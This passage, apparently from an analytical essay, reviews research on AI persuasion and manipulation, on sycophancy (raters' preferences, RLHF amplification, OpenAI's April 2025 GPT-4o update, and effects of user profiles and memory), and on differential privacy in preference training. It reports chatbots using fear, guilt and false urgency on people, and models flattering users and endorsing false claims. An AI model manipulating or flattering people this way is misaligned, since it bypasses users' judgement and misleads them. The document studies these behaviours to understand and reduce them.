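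The researchers counted eight manipulative cues separately from their effects, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how much they changed people's opinions on policy or their willingness to sign a petition, although both did better than the cards.

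Results on the other topics were more mixed. On investments, the instructions to manipulate made people more likely to become surer of a view they already leaned towards, but had no detectable effect on how many changed sides or staked real money. On supplements, the instructions led more people to change sides. In the policy conversations, people tended to change less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned some other group. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting.

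The results cast doubt on the crudest version of the objection, that anybody can be frightened or hurried into anything. They are less reassuring about one-sided argument, since a model that used manipulative cues in fewer than a tenth of its replies changed opinions on policy about as well as one that used them in nearly a third. However, the experiments counted any change of mind, including those caused by ordinary persuasion. They also did not test highly personalized techniques, so they do not show whether knowing someone's particular fears would make appeals to fear more effective.

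How common a weakness is also depends on which population a developer studies. The frequency of each outcome differed between countries on every measure and every topic. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US often resembled each other. Some of this may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or part with money even when no one is manipulating them. Still, a population-level model fitted to Americans might be a poor guide to manipulating Indians, and a manipulator could fix that with a group-level model that varied only by country.

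### Banning a tactic and warning people about it

Defenders of the proposal can reply that shared weaknesses are easier to deal with. The same tactic used on everyone is easier to detect, and a legislature can ban it without finding out who is most susceptible. In 1972, the US Federal Trade Commission introduced a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales, which protects timid and stubborn customers alike. According to Calo, such sales are a problem because customers have had no chance to get into a critical frame of mind and find it hard to end the conversation without being rude. A chatbot that pleads with users when they try to log off would exploit a similar discomfort, and a regulator could respond with a similarly general rule.

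Regulators have been slow to use this advantage. According to Calo, in 2011, twelve years after Hanson and Kysar's articles, the Federal Trade Commission brought its first case against the unfairness of negative option marketing, which charges customers who fail to say no. The website was close to fraud, and very few of the Commission's cases mentioned cognitive bias. In Europe, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains, the AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A tactic that takes one euro from each of ten million people might never meet that test for any of them.

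Warnings have worked better than Hanson and Kysar's pessimism about unlearning biases would suggest. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because chatbots were especially persuasive on them. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed that the chatbot intended to persuade them and quoted its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. A simpler label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also helps.

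A single card can warn everybody about a tactic that is the same for everybody, but to be as informative about a personalized tactic, a card would have to tell each user what the system had inferred about them. The result also fits Acemoglu and colleagues' observation that manipulation fails once users understand the platform's advantage. But the card worked because it was true, and a company that wanted to deceive its customers would not print its real instructions unless the law required it to and somebody checked.

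Regulators could also restrict a tactic directly, so that users would not have to watch for it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, making the AI write short, slow replies reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Personalization added 0.43 points in the earlier political experiments. The comparison is rough because the models and participants differed, but it suggests that limiting how much a chatbot can say would reduce political persuasion far more than limiting what it knows about the user. Limiting how much it can say would also make it worse at explaining anything complicated.

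The reply therefore succeeds only if somebody actually bans the tactics or warns people about them.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Another reply is that the experiments exaggerate the danger. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

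Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because in ordinary life a chatbot can't make people sit through a political argument.

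This is good evidence about covert political persuasion by general-purpose chatbots, and it is more realistic than a paid 15-minute conversation. But the 21-point change shows that the participants could be persuaded. The covert chatbot may have lacked opportunities, since it had to wait for users to bring up the policy. A shopping assistant does not have this problem, because its users arrive wanting to discuss what to buy, and a companion app has an opportunity every time its user says goodnight. The covert chatbot also had one piece of information about each user, their prior view, and still achieved very little. That is evidence against expecting much from a small amount of personal detail, as well as against fearing shared weaknesses.

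Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a broader argument from the same gap. If every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects ought to be visible by now, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects influence to be harder to achieve in the real world than the experiments imply. Both are mainly concerned with persuasion, which Simon distinguishes from manipulation. The absence of a visible effect on politics is weak evidence about whether assistants are selling people things they don't need.

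The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But fading protects people's money less than their opinions. In the last of these experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser who had worked for a fundraising firm. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but participants had already given away the first donation.

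## Sycophancy: what pooled feedback teaches and what a profile adds

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising users when they need correction or disagreement. Most people enjoy agreement and praise, so an assistant can please them without knowing anything about them, but one that knows what a particular user believes can also choose which of those beliefs to confirm. Researchers have measured both what pooled feedback rewards and what a user profile adds, which makes sycophancy a useful test of the proposal. A sycophantic assistant may have no manipulative purpose, but it can still bypass people's judgement, because an answer that confirms what they already think gives them little reason to examine it.

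### Measuring inappropriate agreement

The most direct evidence on the effects of both pooled feedback and profiles comes from a Meta paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts agreement as a fault only when it is *inappropriate agreement*, meaning that the assistant endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreeing that turmeric cures arthritis is sycophantic, but agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun is not.

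The researchers used a language model to grade replies. It first rates how well evidence supports the user's claim, with separate labels for contested claims, matters of faith and personal experiences that nobody else can check. It then scores the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

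### What raters prefer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the site later renamed LM Arena. Community Alignment, built to study differences in values, contains choices by people recruited in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, and how often it was less agreeable. The remaining comparisons were ties.

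| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for inappropriate agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

Raters lean towards agreement, but often where it is warranted. When users made correct factual claims, which a good assistant should agree with, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The gaps are much smaller in the last column, which leaves out warranted agreement.

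Some cases are worse than the averages suggest. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. But pooled feedback evidently does not have to reward sycophancy, and a developer may be able to reduce the problem by changing how it collects the data.

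### From preferences to behaviour

A small gap in raters' preferences can still produce a large change in a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the usual kind of training, in which a language model seeks high scores from a reward model without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The number β (beta) sets how hard the training pushes for high scores. If every agreeing answer scores the same amount more than every correcting answer, the result is:

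new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap in score)

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 52.5% of the time, a 5-point gap as the table defines it. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the agreeing answer about 0.1 higher. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7. This would raise agreement with false claims from 20% to 40% in one model, but only from 1% to 2.7% in another.

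Shapira and colleagues show that, because scores vary from answer to answer, strong training can increase sycophancy even when agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely high. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing answers higher, and optimizing against these models changed behaviour in every configuration they considered.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested another shared source of sycophancy, the written criteria that an AI judge uses to score answers during training. The judge works without a profile of any user. They picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For comparison, they also used criteria that favoured the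 opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model trained with the agreement-encouraging criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when trained with the opposite criteria. The difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps. Criteria for 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the result shows that a badly specified value can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

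### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of sycophancy in ChatGPT also involved pooled feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

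The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In a separate statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

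The same preference for agreement may have helped the update pass testing. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update partly because the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

OpenAI gave memory a smaller role in its account. The update changed how ChatGPT used memory, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. Still, a rule requiring population-level models would have allowed a reward based on everyone's ratings. It might also have hindered part of the remedy, because OpenAI argued that one default personality could not suit 500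 million weekly users and promised more personalization, including a choice of personalities.

### Adding a profile

To measure what a profile adds, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each designed to get an assistant to agree with something it should question. In one, a high-school student asks whether a college application essay is on the right track. The essay is built around a statistic about student housing and mental health that the evidence doesn't support, and the application is due in three days.

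The researchers sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person who had supposedly written them. On average, the matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of a very different person raised it by only 0.35 points, which could easily have been chance. The increase therefore depended on the profile fitting the user, not just on including personal details. Every model became more sycophantic with the matching profile, though the amount varied widely, as these examples show.

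| Model | Inappropriate agreement without a profile | With a matching profile | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% | 2.4 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% | 21.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% | 17.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% | 3.0 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| Average of all 14 models | 22% | 29% | 7.0 points |

The 6.97 points cannot be compared with the gaps in the preference data to show whether profiles or pooled feedback matter more, because the figures measure different things. A gap of 10.6 points reflects which of two finished answers raters chose, while the 6.97 points reflect how often models gave a bad answer. The effect of a preference gap on behaviour depends on how hard the developer trains and how the model behaved beforehand, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the preference data. The messages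 also differed, since many users in the preference data made valid claims and none of the invented people did.

A conversation can have some of the same effect as a profile. When the researchers replaced the profile with about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the invented person's earlier chats, inappropriate agreement rose by 1.7 points. Another person's chats raised it by 2.2 points, while an equally long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. Personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable even when it reveals nothing about the user.

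The profile also had less effect in a long conversation, adding only 1.8 points when the person's own chats came between it and the message. The models may have given less weight to a profile so far back, or the chats may already have contained much of the same information.

### Real users and stored memories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations, which is useful because real people are harder to read than invented ones. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

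Without any information about the user, the models gave sycophantic answers 30% to 73% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while the profile did not change it significantly. Neither significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1.

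These increases are mostly larger than those in the Meta study, but individual detail may not explain all of them. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information itself. In the two models they checked, a more accurate understanding of a student's personality made no detectable difference. They did not give any model another student's profile, which would have helped separate the two explanations. In the Meta study, a mismatched profile had almost no effect, but each message was written around features of the invented person that would make disagreement awkward, such as their politics or professional pride. The ten Reddit conflicts had no such connection to the students.

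Jain and colleagues found clearer evidence that individual detail matters when they asked models to explain political policies. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no detectable difference on average, but explanations matched up to half a point better on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred a student's politics. An assistant cannot slant an explanation towards a user's politics without some idea of what they are. But these models had no stored profile and inferred the students' views from ordinary conversation.

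The way a system creates memories also affects sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation and then asked a related question. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 could answer correctly by itself, it switched to the user's mistaken view 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it instead read notes produced by Mem0, a commercial memory system. The notes averaged 47 tokens and tended to preserve what the user had said but lose the assistant's objections. On science and medical questions, the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

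When simulated users had accepted a correction, sycophancy with Mem0 on the moral questions fell to 6.9%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or summarizing the conversation as a whole, also reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at remembering facts. When users' beliefs were right, the stored notes often corrected models that would otherwise have been wrong, so deleting memories would lose those corrections too.

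Other tests have also found that memory can increase sycophancy. In *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o Mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting users' factual mistakes when it had no memory, and between 38 and 44 with four different memory methods. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on tests of sycophancy caused by memory. They searched specifically for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this does not mean that 97% of ordinary answers are sycophantic.

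### What withholding profiles would remove

In the Meta study, withholding the matching profile would lower the average rate of inappropriate agreement from 29% to 22%, so about three-quarters of it would remain. The rate would fall most for models such as GPT-4o Mini, by about a third, but by only about a twentieth for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both the benefit and the remaining sycophancy are probably smaller in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their invented users state preferences more plainly than real ones do, and that the test messages were written to suit those invented users and provoke agreement. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction. On the other hand, each test involved a single reply, so it could not show whether agreement builds up over months of exchanges between a user and an assistant.

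Even without a profile, an assistant can often detect from a message that the user doesn't want an argument. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the invented people sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and 14% of the time when they invited criticism. This comparison is less exact than the one between profiles because the messages were different, but the gap is nearly three times as large as the average effect of a profile. A rule against stored profiles would not prevent an assistant from responding to a user's tone.

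Differences between models were larger still. Claude 4.6 Opus with a matching profile agreed inappropriately in about 1 reply in 200, while Gemini 2.5 Pro without one did so in nearly half of its replies. A developer with a very sycophantic model would therefore gain more from correcting its general behaviour than from withholding profiles. Shapira and colleagues propose doing this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires knowing when a user's claim is false, but nothing else about the user.

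## Differential privacy: what it bounds and what it leaves open

Even an assistant without user profiles can retain facts about individuals from its training data. For premise 3 to hold, developers need a way to learn from everyone's data without learning much about any one person.

People can be identified in a dataset even after their names are deleted. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released the medical records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter register for the city of Cambridge and used it to look for the governor, William Weld. Six people in the city had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postal area. Sweeney sent his medical records to his office. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani,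 2024) puts the cost of the attack at $20 and argues that anonymization failed because nobody had defined which attacks it was supposed to withstand.

### The definition

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, starts by comparing two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. These are *neighbouring datasets*, D and D′. For example, D′ might contain an invented purchase history in place of one customer's real one. A computation M could be anything from a simple count to the training of a whole model. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible results:

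chance that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × chance that M(D′) is in S

The inequality refers to chances because the computation has to include randomness. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a census that counts 523 women aged 52, including one called Jessie. An observer who knows about the other 522 can work out Jessie's age and sex by subtraction. If the census office adds random noise to the total, it could publish 523 whether or not Jessie was one of the women, so the observer learns only which possibility is somewhat more likely. The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with a version of this method.

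The number ε (epsilon) limits how much a result can change an observer's odds. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain customer has gambling debts. The odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. A result with ε = 1 can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.7, which raises them to about 0.30, a probability of 23%. A result pointing the other way could lower the probability to about 4%. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for a person's choice between two answers, and the same reasoning applies to any two versions of a person's data.

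| ε | Most that the odds can grow | Highest that a 10% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 3 | 20 times | 69% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8, the definition alone gives the customer almost no assurance.

Methods for training AI models usually meet a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, δ is the chance that the limit set by ε fails. Developers make it tiny, often 1 in 100,000.

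### Protecting a record or a person

A developer can also define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in a single record, such as one purchase or one rating. The resulting guarantee is much easier to achieve but protects people much less. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, calculate that if ε = 0.001 for each action, the guarantee for all of a person's data is similar to ε = 1 for somebody with 1,000 recorded actions and ε = 3 for somebody with 3,000.

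Protecting each record separately could hide whether the customer who shops when lonely bought a lamp at one in the morning on a particular Tuesday. It would not necessarily hide the customer's habit of shopping at that hour, which appears in hundreds of records and is what a manipulator would want to know. A rule meant to keep individuals out of a model therefore has to protect all of a user's records together.

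Facebook used the weaker kind of protection when it gave researchers data about links that people had shared. It chose a setting that strongly protected all the actions of the 99% of users who had taken the fewest. The other 1%, the heaviest users, were less protected. On a companion app, the heaviest users may well include the people who are easiest to exploit.

Protection also weakens each time a developer uses the same data. If the ε values of each use are simply added, a company that retrained a model every month at ε = 1 would reach a total of 12 in a year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each use.

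### Randomized response and added noise

Suppose a shop wants to know how many of its million customers have bought something they didn't want because of a false notice that stock was running out. *Randomized response*, a survey technique from 1965, adds noise before the shop receives any answers. Each customer's phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the truth 73% of the time. A customer whose true answer is yes is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be recorded as a "yes" as one whose true answer is no, which is the highest ratio the definition allows at that ε.

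The shop can correct for the false answers because it knows how common they are. If 300,000 customers have fallen for the notice, the shop should receive about 219,000 true yeses and 188,000 false ones. Working backwards from the total number of yeses gives an estimate that is typically within about 1,000 of the true number.

If customers trust the shop with their true answers, it can publish a far more accurate total by adding noise only once, after summing the answers. The shop draws a random number from the *Laplace distribution*, whose curve peaks at zero and has a height at x proportional to e^(−ε|x|), and adds that number to the total. Changing one customer's answer changes the total by at most one, which shifts the curve by the same amount and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published total meets the definition.

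At ε = 1, this noise changes the count by about one customer on average, and the chance that it changes the count by more than ten is about 1 in 22,000. The shop might publish 300,001 or 299,998. Nobody can tell from this figure whether a particular customer fell for the notice, even if they know the other 999,999 answers. Anyone can still learn from it that a false claim of scarcity has worked on 30% of customers.

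The guarantee also allows anyone to use the published total for any purpose, including writing more false notices. Hiding the 30% would require noise of around 100,000 customers, which means setting ε near 0.00001. With that much noise, the shop could not learn whether its customers liked free delivery either. Differential privacy makes no distinction between harmful and useful facts about the population, so a model can still learn shared weaknesses.

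### The smoker who was not in the study

This is a deliberate feature of the definition. Kifer and colleagues use an example from earlier work, in which a large study that ended in 1972 established that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer can use that finding to charge a higher premium to a chain smoker born in the 1980s. The smoker is worse off because of the study, but it cannot have revealed the smoker's data, since it ended before the smoker was born. Kifer and colleagues consider an unwanted inference a privacy breach only if it depends on the person's own data being in the dataset.

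An older, more intuitive standard would have counted the higher premium as a breach. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) explains that Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, later proved that no useful database can meet this standard. Any release that contains real information can be combined with some outside knowledge to disclose something about somebody. Dalenius compared having the database with not having it, whereas differential privacy compares a database that includes a person with one that does not.

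*Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) objects that the new comparison leaves out a real harm. In the paper's example, a hospital answers questions about how many patients fit a description. An observer who knows that Alice is a patient asks how many women in her postal area are in the database, then how many of those have HIV. If the answers are 100 and 99, the observer can be nearly sure that Alice has HIV, and could be just as sure if the hospital deleted her record.

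Noise does not necessarily prevent the inference. By Wang and colleagues' formula, with ε = 0.1 for each question, the estimated share of women with HIV would typically be wrong by about 20 percentage points if 100 women matched the description, but by only 2 points if 1,000 did. The example also shows that a differentially private model need not be population-level, because it can make a separate prediction for every combination of sex and postal area if enough people fit each one.

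Defenders of differential privacy reply that Alice has no control over what other people's records reveal. An early paper, which Wang and colleagues quote, points out that even if she retreated to a mountaintop cave, her neighbours' data would still reveal information about her. Wang and colleagues answer that the hospital does have control, because it decides what to publish, and that Alice gave it her data believing it would protect her. They also doubt that Dwork's proof matters much in practice, because it depends on outside knowledge that may already be revealing. For example, an observer who knows that somebody has had ten times the average number of HIV tests learns little more from the published average.

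Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument about harm, and their opponents about remedies. A customer who loses money to a false claim of scarcity is no better off because the shop learned the trick from data about other people. But the alternative Wang and colleagues propose would not help this customer either. It caps an observer's confidence that a person has a sensitive trait, and they note that the cap can never be lower than the trait's frequency in the data. If 30% of customers have a weakness, the method cannot keep a seller's estimate for any given customer below 30%, and a seller who shows everyone the same notice needs no better estimate.

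### Groups too large to hide

Differential privacy hides a weakness less well as more people share it. Changing the data of k people one at a time takes k steps, and each step can multiply the chance of a result by up to e^ε. A group of k people therefore has a guarantee of kε, a property called *group privacy*. At ε = 0.1, a family of five has a joint guarantee of 0.5, which is still strong, but a thousand people have a joint guarantee of 100, which limits nothing in practice.

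Differential privacy does not protect a secret that several people's data reveal, because an analyst could still learn it if any one of those people were left out. The guidelines by Kifer and colleagues mention genetic data, in which relatives reveal part of a person's genome, and posts that many members of a social group have shared.

Differential privacy can hide a weakness that very few customers share. Suppose an appeal works on only five of the shop's million customers. At ε = 0.1, the noise in a count averages ten customers, so the shop cannot distinguish five from none. But if the appeal works on 2% of customers, the share of exploitable users in the earlier experiment with simulated feedback, then 20,000 people respond to it and an error of ten is negligible. Differential privacy would therefore stop a model from learning what is peculiar to one customer or a handful of them, but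 not from learning that a small minority can be exploited or what its members have in common.

### Adding the guarantee to preference training

Developers can protect a preference model in much the same way as a count. A model learns in small steps. At each step, the developer calculates a *gradient* for each example in a batch, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make it fit that example better, and then adjusts the parameters by the average of these gradients. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), first *clips* any gradient that exceeds a set length, shrinking it to that length so that no example can have more than a fixed influence on the step. It then adds enough random noise to the average to hide an influence of that size.

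Developers also have to choose what to protect, and three recent methods make different choices.

| Method | What it protects | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP-RLHF | All of one user's choices between answers | 3 and 8 | Summaries beat those from the model before preference training 39% and 63% of the time |
| Cho and Sun's reward model | One whole record: the prompt, both answers and the choice | 0.5 to 2 | Predicts 58.9% to 59.7% of unseen choices |
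| PrivDPO | One choice between two answers | 1 | Agrees with 63.6% of unseen choices, against 64.8% without privacy |

AUP-RLHF comes closest to the protection that premise 3 requires, because it covers everything a user has chosen. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomized response is a poor way to provide this protection. If each user makes 50 choices and the total ε is 3, each choice gets an ε of only 0.06. The developer would then record the true choice 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

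Zhang and colleagues instead average all of a user's gradients into one. If users broadly agree, these averages lie close together, and the method removes users whose averages lie far from the rest. Each remaining user then has little effect on the result, so the method needs less noise. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with 1,800 users who made 50 choices each, using GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 3, a small Gemma model's summaries won 39% of comparisons with those it had produced before preference training, so the private training made the model worse. At ε = 8, they won 63%, but at that setting an observer's suspicion could, in the worst case, rise from 10% to 99.7%.

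The method also treats the prompts and answers as public. This is reasonable when a company pays people to compare answers to its own prompts, but not when the prompts come from users. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but its details might identify the writer. Cho and Sun's method therefore protects the whole record.

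Cho and Sun apply differential privacy only to the reward model, and they keep most of that model fixed. They take an existing language model with about two billion parameters and train a single extra layer with 2,049 parameters. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so training fewer parameters harms the model less. The original language model then writes several answers to a prompt, and the system picks the one the reward model scores highest. Picking an answer does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it does not use the training data again.

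With 32,000 training examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the reward model predicted 58.9% of unseen choices at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that applied privacy to the language model itself reached 52% to 53%, though Cho and Sun had to score them differently. Quadrupling ε made little difference, so noise was probably not the main limit. Cho and Sun suggest that the main limit was the fixed language model, because a single extra layer can only use what that model already represents.

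*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. Jiang and colleagues first tried ordinary DP-SGD with it. On HH-RLHF at ε = 16, the trained model agreed with 55% of unseen choices, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long. They then developed PrivDPO, which protects only the choice and treats the text as public. Reversing a choice moves the gradient only along one line, which the text of the two answers determines, so PrivDPO adds randomness along that line alone. At ε = 1, it pushes the model towards the chosen answer 73% of the time and towards the rejected answer the rest of the time. The pushes towards the chosen answer are somewhat harder than usual, and the average push equals the normal one.

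PrivDPO lowered the performance of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 1.2 percentage points, about the variation that Jiang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. But it protects much less than DP-SGD. Somebody who made 50 choices, each with ε = 1, would have a combined guarantee of ε = 50, so PrivDPO could hide their opinion on one pair of answers without hiding a consistent political leaning.

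Across the three methods, accuracy was highest where the protection was narrowest. This is only a rough pattern, because the models, datasets and measures differed, but it matches the theory. A developer who wants to protect whole users can make up for the lost accuracy by recruiting more of them. Cho and Sun prove that the extra error from privacy falls with the square of the number of examples. Doubling the data halves the ordinary error but cuts the error from privacy to a quarter, so with enough data, privacy adds almost nothing to the total error.

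This is good for developers but does little to protect against weaknesses that people share. All three methods are designed to reproduce shared preferences, so a private model that predicts the choices in HH-RLHF well will probably also learn the raters' preference for agreeable answers.

### Small groups pay more

Differential privacy may reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Watson compares a group of 10,000 people with a group of 100. At ε = 0.1, the noise in a count averages ten people, which is 0.1% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller. Relative to group size, the noise is therefore a hundred times as large for the smaller group, while sampling error is only ten times as large.

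Clipping can add to the problem. In a preference model, the size of an example's gradient depends on how badly the model predicts it. Suppose 90 users choose a brief answer over a long one, and ten choose the long one. Without clipping, the model settles on a 90% chance that a user prefers the brief answer. At that point, each of the 90 choices pulls the model towards brevity with a strength of 0.1, and each of the ten pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9, so the total pull in each direction is 9.

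Suppose the developer clips every pull at 0.3. The majority's pulls are smaller than that, but the minority's total falls from 9 to 3. The model moves towards the majority until the two sides balance again, when it predicts a 97% chance that the brief answer is preferred. It now underestimates the minority's share by two-thirds, even before the developer adds noise. Cho and Sun's design reduces this distortion because it limits how large gradients can get, so they seldom need clipping.

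AUP-RLHF could exclude a minority altogether. At each step, it drops any user whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half the users in the batch. If a tenth of users shared tastes very different from everyone else's, the method would generally drop them all and train on the rest. Whether this happens in practice depends on how sharply real users differ.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Watson cites an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler as showing that privacy makes models less fair. They trained a neural network on a standard dataset for predicting income and measured the difference between two groups in how often the network made a favourable prediction. With ε = 0.1, the difference rose from 0.131 to 0.136, well within the margin of error, and overall accuracy barely changed. The experiment also measured a gap in predictions, not in accuracy.

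A model that has learned little about a group of 100 people has also learned little about the weaknesses peculiar to them, which helps limit manipulation. But the group gets an assistant suited to other people's tastes, and it can still exploit the weaknesses they share with everyone else.

### What users type

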